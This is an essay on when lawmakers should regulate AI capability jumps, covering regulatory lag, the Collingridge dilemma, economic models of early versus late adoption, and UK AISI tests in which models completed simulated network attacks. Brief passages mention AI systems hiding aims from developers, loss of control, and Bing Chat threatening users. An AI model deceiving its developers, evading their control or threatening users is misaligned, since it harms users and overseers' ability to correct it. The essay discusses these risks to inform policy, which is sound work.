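# Lawmakers and the Timing of AI Regulation: Acting on Capability Jumps Before They Become Crises

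## Capability jumps, legislatures and regulatory lag

Lawmakers can address a new AI capability before it exists, when its first signs appear, or after it has done harm. The choice matters most for frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. These models write text and software, answer questions and carry out tasks on a computer. Developers can release a new one to millions of people in a day, while legislatures usually need months or years to pass a statute.

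A capability jump is a gain in what AI systems can do that is large or sudden enough to make existing rules or defences inadequate. Whether a gain qualifies therefore depends partly on those rules and defences. For example, a modest improvement can qualify if it crosses a threshold that a bank's security checks relied on, but doubling a test score does not if no rule or defence depended on the old score.

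In the simplest case a new ability appears: a model finds a kind of software flaw that no earlier model could find.

In other cases, a model already had the ability but failed too often to be useful, and then it becomes reliable. The change looks more sudden than it is because errors compound over many steps. If one error ruins the whole task, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time will finish a fifty-step task about once in 200 attempts. At 99% per step, it will finish about 60% of the time.

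An ability can also become cheap and widely available without improving. OpenAI had sold software developers access to similar language models before it launched ChatGPT as a free website in late 2022. Tekla Emborg writes in *The EU's Pacing Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2023) that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, while Instagram took two and a half years.

A large fall in price can belong on this list even when it brings no new ability. *Recurring Dilemmas* (Bennett Moses, 2007) argues that technology bears directly on law when it makes new conduct possible, and that making a product slightly faster or cheaper rarely calls for a legal response. But some price falls are very large, such as the 100,000-fold drop in the cost of DNA sequencing in about a decade. An earlier article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change* (Bennett Moses, 2003), describes how a change in cost alone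 can matter to law. Digital copying left the reasons for copyright intact but changed the cost of infringing and enforcing it. Lawmakers have a practical reason to treat price falls separately, because a test of each new model before release could catch a new ability, and repeated tests could catch growing reliability, but a price cut on an old model would not trigger a test.

### What a legislature can do, and what an executive can do alone

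Passing a statute is the slowest way for a legislature to act. A committee can hold a hearing within weeks, put developers and their critics on the record, and learn whether there is a problem. It can also demand documents and, in many systems, compel them. A legislature can pay for its own expertise, as the US Congress did from 1972 to 1995 through its Office of Technology Assessment, which warned in 1986 that technological change was outpacing the legal structure around it. It can also authorize an agency or minister to set or change rules without a new statute, and then oversee how they use that authority.

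An executive acting alone can move faster than a legislature, but it relies largely on powers the legislature has already granted. It can direct its agencies, decide what software the government buys and on what terms, negotiate voluntary agreements with companies, and use powers in older statutes. In the United States it cannot create a crime or spend money that Congress has not appropriated, and the next president can revoke its orders without Congress. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 used the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers of the largest models to report their safety tests. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Eight months later, *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* (Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues, 2025), a journal editorial comparing AI rules across jurisdictions, still used the order to represent the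 United States.

In parliamentary systems the line between legislature and executive is less sharp, because the government normally commands a majority in the legislature. Members can still press for more regulation than ministers want. Currie and colleagues describe a 2023 British bill from the House of Lords that would have set up an AI Authority. The government preferred to leave AI to existing regulators and had no obligation to support the bill.

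### The pacing problem and the Collingridge dilemma

The pacing problem is the claim that technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. The standard statement is in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). In its second chapter, the law professor Gary Marchant describes the gap between technological change and its legal management as growing.

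Marchant divides the problem into two parts, the first of which is that many statutes are written as if conditions will not change. In 1990 Congress set increasingly strict duties for US states with polluted air and tied them to a specific ozone limit, 0.12 parts per million averaged over an hour, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. The agency changed both the level and the form of the limit in 1997. The system of duties no longer made sense under the new limit, and years of litigation followed.

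Regulation also lags because lawmaking institutions are slowing down. Legislatures take up an issue during rare "windows", often opened by a crisis, and may then not return to it for decades. Agencies must produce more and more analysis to defend each rule in court. Courts take years to decide a case. When an appeals court ruled in 2001 on Microsoft's alleged abuse of its market power, it complained that it was judging conduct six years old, an eternity in that industry.

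The claim that law is often slow seems well supported by Marchant's evidence, but the claim that the gap between law and technology is growing across the board is more of an inference. Marchant documents technological change with counts of patents, journals, transistors and DNA sequences. For the law, he relies on cases, which he calls anecdotal, and a long list of experts who say it is behind. He also acknowledges a dispute about how far agency rulemaking has slowed.

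David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is young, society can control it, but nobody knows enough about its harmful social consequences to justify doing so. By the time those consequences are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018).

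The philosopher Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that to avoid a harm, people must know that a technology causes it or will cause it, and must be able to change the technology. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 anyone could have altered its design and use, but nobody could have foreseen smog or leaded petrol. By the time everybody could see the harm, other technologies had developed around the car, so changing it meant changing them too.

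The pacing problem is about speed, while the dilemma is about knowledge and control. If a parliament in 1908 could have passed any law overnight, the pacing problem would largely have vanished, but its members still would not have known what rules to write for the car.

A law that lags behind the science may be too strict rather than too weak. In 1958 Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned every food additive that caused cancer in animals. Scientists soon found that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts insisted that only Congress could change the rule. Congress did so in 1996, 38 years after the ban, and ignorance does not explain most of that delay.

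The two problems make each other worse, since a slow legislature gives a technology more time to become entrenched. Croy's main objection to Collingridge is that how much can be predicted varies. A forecaster in 1990 could say far more about the electric car than one in 1908 could about cars in general. A new frontier model seems closer to the electric car, because it usually resembles its predecessors.

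### The four stages of regulatory lag

Regulatory lag is the time from a technical change to a rule in force that deals with it. It has four stages:

- Recognition runs from the change until a responsible public body understands that there is a problem.
- Decision runs from there until lawmakers adopt a measure.
- Implementation runs until people must actually obey it.
- Adjustment is the further time needed to correct the rule once it turns out not to fit.

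In an invented example of how months of regulatory delay add up, a country's law lets banks accept a customer's voice as proof of identity over the telephone. On 1 March 2027, a developer releases a model that can imitate anyone's voice live from a ten-second recording.

| Stage | Dates | What happens | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | 1 March to 1 October 2027 | Banks log the losses as ordinary fraud until the banking supervisor finds the common cause | 7 months |
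| Decision | 1 October 2027 to 1 July 2028 | Parliament holds hearings, drafts a bill and passes it | 9 months |
| Implementation | 1 July 2028 to 1 July 2029 | The supervisor writes technical rules and banks replace their systems | 12 months |
| Adjustment | 1 July 2029 to 1 March 2030 | Fraudsters have moved to live video, which the rules omit, and the supervisor amends them | 8 months |

The legislature accounts for nine months of the three-year lag, so halving that time would shorten the total by about an eighth. Reporting losses earlier, or letting the supervisor act before the statute passes, might shorten it more.

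Implementation can easily take longer than this, because binding rules often rely on technical standards. Chris Meserole, head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, complained that an international standard on AI risk management took four to five years, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* from ITU, the UN agency for telecommunications.

Anyone measuring real lags has to decide which responses end the lag. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, an article about robots that run on general AI models, proposes a strict test. A response counts only if it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers funded help, which excludes public statements and preliminary consultations. Liu adds that speed alone can be a misleading measure. If only the largest of the invented banks had to report fraud, the supervisor might respond promptly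 to what it saw and miss most of the damage.

### The objection that the law already applies

Many legal scholars think the idea that law trails behind technology is careless. Bennett Moses wrote in 2003 that people who complain that the law has failed to keep up usually don't define what keeping up would mean. She points out that all conduct is already subject to law, and that killing someone with a newly invented device is murder. The general rules on fraud, negligence and defective products still apply when new technologies appear.

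Courts cannot decline a case because the technology is new. In 1955, an English court heard a dispute about a contract accepted by telex. Existing rules covered acceptance by telephone, which counts on receipt, and acceptance by post, which followed a different rule. The judges had to choose, and treated telex like the telephone.

On this view the useful question is which rule fails, and why. Bennett Moses's article of 2007 gives four answers, and the invented banks can illustrate each:

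- The new conduct may need a special law. Nothing in the fictional country's law obliges the developer to warn anyone before releasing the voice model.
- The existing law may be uncertain. Lawyers could argue over whether a cloned voice is a forged signature.
- A rule may cover too much or too little, as when a ban on playing recordings to a bank misses speech that a machine generates live.
- A rule may be obsolete because its premise has gone. The permission to identify customers by voice assumed that voices are hard to copy.

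Fraud law covered the calls in the example from the first day, so a parliament that responded by creating a new crime of AI fraud would have overlooked the rule that had actually failed. Crootof and Ard's *Structuring Techlaw* identifies a different kind of uncertainty, about which public body has authority over the matter.

Some writers treat the lag as a virtue. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that the law should not chase technology at all, because technological forecasts are too unreliable and early legislation is too prone to biased enforcement and to capture by the interests it regulates. Currie and colleagues take the opposite view. Judge Frank Easterbrook argued in 1996 that a special law for computers makes no more sense than a "law of the horse", and they reply that AI systems are too opaque, too autonomous and too widely embedded for general legal principles to suffice.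 They base their argument on the features of the technology and do not test how courts have coped.

The objection seems right about a large share of cases and is a useful check for anyone drafting a bill, but how far it applies depends on the harm. A lawsuit works when the victim can find the person responsible, prove the cause and recover the loss afterwards. It works badly when the harm is spread over millions of people or cannot be undone, or when the culprit cannot pay. A court also cannot set up a testing institute or order a whole industry to report what its models can do. Bennett Moses herself calls judge-made law slow and piecemeal, and grants that the image of law struggling to catch up contains "an important insight".

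### Two calendars

A US Congress lasts two years, and any bill that has not become law by the end lapses and must be reintroduced in the next Congress. In practice the time is shorter, because budgets and elections take up much of the second year. If a committee recognises a capability jump in the fifteenth month, Congress has at most nine months left to enact a bill in response.

Together, the leading developers release a frontier model every few weeks or months. OpenAI launched ChatGPT in late November 2022 and GPT-4 in mid-March 2023, less than four months later. If the industry released one model every two months, twelve would come out while a bill took a full two-year Congress to become law. The EU's slower procedure had the same problem, since the 2021 proposal for its AI Act had no category for general-purpose models.

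In a 2003 passage that Marchant and colleagues reprint, Steven Popper of the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute, wrote that governments must choose between responding faster, at the risk of acting badly, and keeping their own pace but mattering less. Keeping up is easier than the number of releases suggests, because most new models are not capability jumps and need no new law. A legislature has to keep up only with the few that make an existing rule or defence ineffective, though it can rarely tell from the release schedule which ones those are.

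## Acting early or waiting: the arguments and the formal models

A government that cannot yet tell whether a new AI capability is dangerous can act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this choice, which resembles the Collingridge dilemma, the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

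### The case for acting early

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of frontier models, and asked three scholars to prepare a report on how the state should govern AI. In the resulting report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) take no side on any particular bill but give several of the main reasons for acting early.

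One argument for acting early is that some harms may be permanent. Its proponents write that powerful AI without safeguards could cause severe and in some cases irreversible harm, though they add that experts disagree about how likely this is. A government that waits too long can correct its mistake afterward only if the harm can be repaired.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) applies this to the possibility that people lose control of an AI system. Preventing that would take a lot of advance work on technical safety problems and on governments' capacity to test models. If progress is very fast and AI systems commonly hide aims that differ from their developers' (which researchers call deceptive alignment), waiting until the risk is clear might not leave enough time for this work. The report also advises policymakers to consider the downsides of preparing for a risk that may never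 materialise.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor object that nobody can put a meaningful probability on such events, because there is "no past data to calibrate our predictions" (*AI Snake Oil*, 2024, quoted in Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, 2025). This seems right about precise percentages, but it does not show that the probability is low. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* gives the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which had nine successful launches before it exploded in 1986. Those launches were part of the reason engineers neglected warnings about the tenth. The objection has more force against strong measures. Almost any technology could conceivably do permanent harm, so a government needs at least a rough idea of the odds before it bans one.

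Early choices can also become hard to change. Bommasani and colleagues cite the internet, where design and governance decisions shaped what came later. The economist Joshua Gans gives two more examples in *Regulating the Direction of Innovation* (2024). Petrol cars beat electric cars at the beginning of the twentieth century. People knew for decades that petrol cars polluted more, but drivers began to switch in large numbers only recently. After the Second World War, nuclear engineers could choose between heavy-water and light-water reactors. Heavy-water reactors initially had lower running costs and were probably safer, but light-water reactors went into submarines, and private companies then built power stations with similar designs.

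Gans also gives examples of late regulation that worked. Governments got rid of leaded petrol and ozone-damaging refrigerants after both had become standard products. Regulation first stimulated research into alternatives and then pushed companies to adopt them. So entrenchment makes late action harder but not impossible, and how much harder depends a lot on whether anyone has developed an alternative.

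The claim that evidence will arrive too late is more contested. Casper and colleagues argue that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect whole classes of risk, partly because companies control much of the information. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, a web-browsing assistant that sometimes threatened users. Microsoft patched the problems but never published a report on their causes. Some effects are also harder to measure than others. Developers can fairly easily train a model not to make openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler biases survive that training and are harder to detect.

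Casper and colleagues also treat calls for more evidence as a well-known delaying tactic. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". They pair his statement with a 2024 letter in which Representative Zoe Lofgren and others opposed SB 1047, saying that current evidence did not justify its precautions. The comparison shows that companies can abuse this argument, but not that Lofgren was wrong. The US Surgeon General had already concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, while nobody in 2024 had comparable evidence that AI models would cause mass casualties.

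Waiting may not produce neutral evidence either. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of the evidence that organisations cite in public comments on US federal AI policy, describes a danger called information capture, in which regulated companies supply so much technical material that they gain control over the decision. A regulator that postpones a rule until it has more evidence may be waiting for evidence from the companies it would regulate.

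Casper and colleagues want governments to begin with rules that produce evidence, a milder remedy than their criticism might suggest, and they list 15 goals for such rules. Bommasani and colleagues similarly favour duties to publish information, whistleblower protection, outside testing and a system for reporting harmful incidents. A government can adopt all of these without knowing which danger is real, but it would need to know that to ban a capability sensibly. The argument that evidence arrives late therefore supports early disclosure much better than it supports early bans.

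### The case for waiting

Newsom said in his veto that California's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. The policy analyst Adam Thierer argued more generally in *Permissionless Innovation* (2014) that governments should allow experiments with new technology by default and deal with problems if they arise.

Supporters of waiting worry that early rules will aim at the wrong target. The investor Martin Casado, whom Casper and colleagues quote, wrote in 2024 that governments should depart from existing regulation only once they understand the marginal risks of AI, meaning the dangers it adds to those of ordinary computer systems. The Delaney Clause, which Congress took 38 years to correct, is a good example of an early rule that aimed at the wrong target.

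How much this matters depends on the rule. Lawmakers must be right about the danger if they ban a particular design, but if they only make developers disclose test results, they mainly have to choose the right developers. Even that choice is difficult, and Bommasani and colleagues describe thresholds based on computing power or numbers of users as imperfect but necessary. They want lawmakers to be able to change what a threshold measures as well as its value.

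Early rules may also protect the leading companies. A large developer can spread the cost of lawyers and audits over many customers, and it can spare staff to help write the rules. Exempting small developers would reduce the problem. But the leading companies can also gain from having no rules, so their support for or opposition to a bill is weak evidence of whether the bill is good.

Casper and colleagues make a related complaint about a 2024 article, *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, which asked for a high standard of evidence before "highly committal" policy. They report that five of its seventeen authors had ties to AI companies that the article did not list. A later note said that several authors had unlisted affiliations but did not name them. These ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't refute it. The two camps also disagree less than their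 slogans suggest. The article's first author, Rishi Bommasani, later became a lead writer of the California report, which accepts simulations, predictions and historical cases as evidence alongside observed harms.

Regulation can also deprive society of useful inventions. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites a finding by Galasso and Luo that patenting of implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product liability law. That drop is large, but the loss to society is harder to judge because some of the abandoned implants may have been bad ones. The finding also complicates the case for relying on courts rather than early rules, since product liability is a remedy that courts apply after someone has been harmed.

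In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend resilience, a middle course between early restrictions and doing nothing. It means preparing society to limit damage and recover from it, whatever AI turns out to do. Stronger defences against hacking, for instance, are useful whether or not the hackers use AI. Resilience doesn't require accurate forecasts, but it doesn't help much if a single event can do permanent damage before anyone responds. Governments must also pay for it and build it in advance, so it is itself a kind of early action.

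The case for waiting also assumes that the government will learn something by waiting, though its supporters seldom say so. Economists have built several formal models of the choice, which disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about this learning and about whether society can reverse its decision.

### If time reveals the danger

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, a working paper that appeared in a journal in 2024, imagine a planner who decides at every moment which sectors of the economy use an old technology and which use a new one. The new technology improves faster. It may also be of a dangerous kind, and the planner's estimate of that probability is μ. If it is dangerous, a disaster will strike at a random time, at an average rate of λ per year. Each year without a disaster is therefore good news, and μ falls according to the equation

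dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ)

After a disaster, every sector that uses the new technology suffers damage in proportion to how capable the technology has become. The planner would then want them all to return to the old technology, but each sector has a probability η of being unable to switch back. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is secondary schools, which might not be able to give up language models even after it became clear that the models harmed learning.

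Before any disaster, a sector should adopt the new technology if

yearly gain > μ × λ × η × value lost if the sector is stuck

The right-hand side is the yearly chance of a disaster, multiplied by the chance of being stuck (η) and by everything the sector would lose from then on. In this model, the only reason to delay is that a sector might be unable to switch back. If every sector could switch back at once, η would be zero, and the planner should adopt the new technology wherever it is better today.

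The best policy is to adopt the technology gradually, starting in sectors where a disaster would do little damage and expanding to others as the estimated chance that the technology is dangerous falls. In a numerical example, Acemoglu and Lensman set that chance at 20% initially, the average time to a disaster at 20 years if the technology is dangerous, and the chance of a sector being stuck with the new technology at one half. Damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. On these assumptions, the estimated chance of danger drops to about 8% after 20 years without a disaster and to about 3% after 40. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6% a year.

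If it grows by 3.8% a year, full adoption takes almost 60 years. There are two reasons for society to be slower to adopt a better technology. First, a more capable technology does more damage if it goes wrong. Second, when the benefits are growing quickly, most of them lie far in the future, so a short delay at the start sacrifices little of the total benefit.

Private companies will adopt the technology faster than the planner would, because they bear only part of the damage. A tax on use can correct this if the government sets it separately for each sector, but a single tax for all sectors often can't, because the sectors most dangerous to society may be among the most profitable. It may then be better to bar the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date and let the others decide for themselves.

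The advice to go slowly is more convincing than the 40-year figure. In the example, both technologies start out equally good, so the planner gives up almost nothing by waiting in the early years. Acemoglu and Lensman say the right numbers are hugely uncertain. They also acknowledge that faster adoption can be better if regulation can prevent misuse.

Their most important assumption is that years without a disaster are equally informative whether nobody uses the technology or everybody does. They argue that people can gradually recognise many misuses before a technology is in full use. This is plausible for some AI harms and doubtful for others.

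### If only use reveals the danger

Joshua Gans drops that assumption in his paper on learning about harms. In his model, a regulator chooses how widely society uses AI in each of two periods, on a scale x from 0 to 1. Each unit of use brings a benefit b. With probability μ the technology is harmful, and each unit then also does damage d, which is larger than b. If the technology is harmful, the chance that the regulator finds out during the first period equals x in that period. A trial in a tenth of the economy therefore has only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a real danger, while full use is certain to expose it.

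Suppose first that the regulator can withdraw the technology. The value of adopting it everywhere at once is

(b − μd) + δ(1 − μ)b

The first part is the expected result of the first period. The second part is the benefit of continuing in the second period only if the technology has proved safe, where δ is the weight on the future. The sum can be positive even if the first part is negative, so a regulator who expects a loss in the first period may still want to adopt quickly because what it learns is worth the loss.

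The conclusion changes when society cannot reverse adoption. Gans compares each case with one in which the regulator learns nothing. He calls the regulator optimistic if the expected benefit exceeds the expected damage. He calls learning without public use "lab learning".

| How the regulator learns | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt faster | Slower if optimistic, faster if pessimistic |
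| In the lab | No change | Slower if optimistic, no change if pessimistic |

A pessimistic regulator facing an irreversible choice would reject the technology altogether if there were nothing to learn from trying it. The chance to learn is a reason to try a little of it.

Gans thinks that laboratory tests work well when the laboratory resembles the world, as it does for medicines and building materials, but less well when the harm depends on how people react. For example, an AI system might make exams useless and discourage pupils, but over several years also give them better ways to learn, and no test before release could show which effect is larger. By the same reasoning, laboratory tests could show whether an AI model can find flaws in software, because that depends mostly on the model. The argument for delay is therefore stronger for dangerous technical abilities than for broad social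 effects.

His results also complicate the case for resilience. If adoption is reversible and only use reveals harm, a government that is good at limiting damage has less reason to hurry adoption, because finding the harm early prevents less damage. People who recommend both strong defences and rapid release are therefore recommending partial substitutes.

In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans compares bans with liability for harm. In his model, two versions of a new technology compete, and society can learn how dangerous each one is only by using it. He finds that liability after the fact often works better than restrictions in advance, because companies take expected harm into account when they choose what to develop and adopt. This supports the case for waiting, but only for moderate harms. He assumes that the harm is at most about twice as large as the gain from one technical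 advance, so enough further research can make even a harmful technology worth having. That assumption is unreasonable for a catastrophe, and no company could pay for the damage a catastrophe would cause.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, study tests that developers run before general release. They find that compulsory testing alone is not enough, but that combining it with liability comes close to the best outcome if tests are cheap.

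### Regulating a company that knows more than the government

A developer usually knows more about its technology than a regulator does, and it may receive a larger share of the benefits than it bears of the harms. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) look for the policy with the best worst-case result when the regulator does not even know what the developer is able to learn.

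They call the danger weak optimism. As long as no disaster happens, a developer may be just confident enough to continue at every step, even though the regulator would stop if it had the same information. A tax that rises steadily with the amount of research does not prevent this, and worst-case losses have no limit. The best policy is a fixed fee for starting, no further tax, and a hard limit on how far the research may go. The developer can still stop before the limit if it finds something alarming. If the regulator also learns, it should adjust the limit based on what it knows, which makes its own expertise valuable.

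In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a developer who chooses how far to scale up a technology in each period and can never scale it back. Both use and the passage of time bring information, but wider use may permanently spread something dangerous, and waiting delays the benefits. Some side effects may become visible only after enough people have used the technology for long enough.

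Their answer is a speed limit, a cap on the scale of the technology in each period that the regulator adjusts as it learns. The regulator sets the cap where it would stop if it controlled the technology itself, and the developer can't go beyond it. If the developer chooses to go more slowly, it keeps open the option of stopping later, and Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well on average as if the regulator had made every choice.

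They also show that the regulator never has a reason to abandon this policy halfway through. That matters in a democracy, because one legislature generally cannot stop the next from changing the policy. No other policy has both this property and the same worst-case guarantee.

The speed limit is optimal in Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, but putting it into practice would be harder. They assume that the regulator can measure the scale of the technology and that no developer ever exceeds the limit. They leave open who should set the limit and how anyone would monitor it. The limit also has to change with the evidence, so writing a fixed number into a statute would not implement their policy.

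They also don't think that the moment to use it has necessarily come. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Koh and Sanguanmoo wrote in 2026 that this seems premature in hindsight, since stronger systems had not caused significant harm and had taught people a great deal. That is a fair point about what happened, but a weaker argument about the decision in 2023, because a risk that turned out well may still have been a bad one to take. The space shuttle Challenger, for example, launched successfully nine times before it broke apart on its tenth launch.

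### What a delay has to be used for

Time can also let people reduce the danger, as well as learn how large it is. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a frontier laboratory that divides its computing power among customers, research on stronger models and safety research. A regulator promises to keep the monthly chance of an irreversible loss of control below roughly 1%, and to limit any delay in progress to 12 months so that a rival country does not take the lead.

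Whether it can keep both promises depends on how productive safety research is, which nobody has measured. In Li Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. The danger of the final AI model is about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research has to halve it almost six times. If the laboratory used all its computing power for safety, that would take about 17 of the 30 months the deadline allows. Keeping both promises is therefore impossible if safety research is less than 57% as productive as the scenario assumes.

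If productivity is 69% or more, the regulator can keep both promises. The laboratory first spends a year only on safety. Computing power keeps growing during that year, so the laboratory can then follow its original development path with a smaller share of its computers and use the rest for more safety work. At that threshold, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of services.

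A delay in which nobody learns anything useful can raise the chance of catastrophe. One proposal reserves minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, which slows research on stronger models. If the safety research achieves nothing, this raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the laboratory spends longer with each dangerous model. A complete 12-month pause can still lower the chance by 4.7 points if it comes at the start, when the models are less dangerous, because the laboratory returns with more computing power and passes through the later stages faster. If the pause begins after about month 13, it raises the risk.

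These figures are the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than data, so they would be a poor basis for a law. The structure of the argument is more useful, because it requires anyone who proposes a pause to explain what people will do during the pause and why that should reduce the danger.

### A two-period example

An example with invented numbers shows how these assumptions change the answer. A technology brings a gain of 10 in each of two periods, which count equally. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case its use also does harm of 30 in the first period and 70 in the second.

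| Policy | First period | Second period | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt with no way to stop | 10 − 6 = 4 | 10 − 14 = −4 | 0 |
| Wait, if time alone reveals the danger | 0 | 80% of 10 = 8 | 8 |
| Adopt with a power to stop after the first period | 10 − 6 = 4 | 80% of 10 = 8 | 12 |
| Try it at one-tenth scale, if only use reveals the danger | 0.4 | 8 − 1.2 = 6.8 | about 7 |

Adopting the technology with no way to stop has an expected value of zero, because the expected harm over the two periods cancels the gains. Waiting gives up the first period's gains but ensures that society adopts only a safe technology. If society can adopt now and stop later, it gains something in the first period and avoids the much larger harm in the second.

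The calculation assumes that a trial at a tenth of full use is certain to reveal the danger, and that nobody can withdraw this use afterwards. If the government could withdraw it, the trial would be worth 8.4. Under the rule Joshua Gans uses, the trial would have only a one-in-ten chance of exposing a danger and would be worth about 0. Even if the trial exposed no danger, the regulator would learn too little to justify adoption. Waiting would also be worth 0 if only use could reveal the danger, because the regulator would learn nothing before the second period.

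The power to stop raises the value of adoption from 0 to 12, but only if the government can use it as soon as the second period begins. Suppose the government has no such power and starts drafting a law when the danger appears. If the harm builds up evenly, the value of adoption falls by 1.2 for each tenth of the second period that passes before the law takes effect. After a third of the period, adoption is worth 8, the same as waiting. If each period lasts three years, the government therefore has one year to bring the law into force before adoption becomes worth less than waiting. A response that took three years, as in the earlier example of the cloned voices, would leave adoption worth 0, the same as having no power to stop.

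This result depends on several assumptions, including that the danger becomes apparent during the first period. If it stays hidden until the second, the government has no reason to use its power in time.

The harm in the first period must also be bearable. If time alone reveals the danger, waiting becomes the better choice when that harm rises from 30 to more than 50, or when the chance of danger exceeds one in three. If a catastrophe is permanent from the first day, a power to stop later is useless, and the argument for acting before release is much stronger.

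The government must also be willing to act. By the second period, companies and customers will depend on the technology and may fight its withdrawal. If there is less than a two-in-three chance that the government will use its power, waiting is again better. Wrongly stopping safe technologies also reduces the value of adoption, from 12 to 8 if the government stops half of them.

Finally, stopping has to be physically possible. A developer that runs an AI model on its own computers can switch it off. Once the developer has published the model's files for anyone to download, nobody can recall every copy, so the government has to make its decision before publication.

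## How much warning capability jumps give

A government can withdraw a dangerous technology in time only if somebody notices the danger early. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, reported that a model had completed the institute's simulated attack on a company's computer network for the first time. AISI had tracked hacking ability since 2023, so a legislator who followed its work would have known that models were improving quickly, but would have found it much harder to predict when one would complete the whole attack.

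### Why steady progress can look sudden

AISI's simulated attack, The Last Ones, has 32 steps, from exploring the network to controlling it. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours to complete them. Errors compound here as in the earlier example of a fifty-step task. If the steps are equally hard and independent, and one failure ends the attack, a model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time will complete about 3% of its attacks. At 97% per step it will complete about 38%, and at 99% about 72%. Tests of single steps would therefore reveal little about how quickly completed attacks were becoming common.

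The real results in AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* follow a similar pattern. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and never finished the attack. Its later model, Claude Mythos Preview, averaged 22 steps, a little over a third more, but finished the attack in 3 of 10 attempts.

Real steps are not independent, and the simple calculation fits these results only loosely. It implies that a model that averages 16 steps succeeds at each one about 95% of the time and should complete about two attacks in ten, while a model that averages 22 should complete four or five. Both models did worse. With so few attempts this may be bad luck, but it could also happen if a few steps are much harder than the others and stop most attacks. Something like this happened in Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment, where Mythos Preview got stuck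 in the ordinary IT sections. Testers can therefore give better warning if they know which steps block today's models than if they report only an average.

AISI soon received a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, according to AISI's May 2026 post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* Both versions had the same name, so a law that required tests only when a developer announced a new model could have missed the improvement. Mythos Preview also did better when each attempt could use more tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Its results were still improving at AISI's limit of 100 million tokens.

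### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers argued about sudden gains before any model could carry out such an attack. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability "emergent" if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it. On some arithmetic tests, models did little better than chance until they reached a certain size, then improved rapidly. Extrapolating from the smaller models would not have predicted this.

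Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these jumps came from how researchers scored the tests. A common method gives no credit for a long sum with one wrong digit. When Schaeffer and his colleagues gave partial credit, the same models' scores improved smoothly. In a large collection of tests, more than 92% of the reported emergent abilities appeared under just two scoring methods.

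The reply showed that some of the surprise was avoidable, but the jumps can still be harmful. A bank loses nothing until a burglar opens all five locks on its vault, but knowing that four are open would give it some warning. Partial scores can similarly warn that a model is getting close to completing a harmful task.

Later research found that only some abilities are predictable. OpenAI said in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had predicted the model's performance on a set of programming problems, using models trained with at most a thousandth of the computing power. It also said that some abilities remained hard to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) found smooth, predictable improvement in only 39% of the cases it examined.

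Snell and colleagues (2024) tried a more direct method in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*. They gave small models extra training on a task, which made the ability appear earlier, and used the results to estimate when it would appear without that training. In some cases this worked for models trained with up to four times as much computing power. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was increasing by a factor of four to five each year, so the method would have given somewhat less than a year of warning.

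The dispute was mainly about the size of models. Since late 2024, developers have also made large gains by training models to reason at length and by letting them work for longer, which a forecast based on size alone would miss.

### How the trends in hacking ability fared

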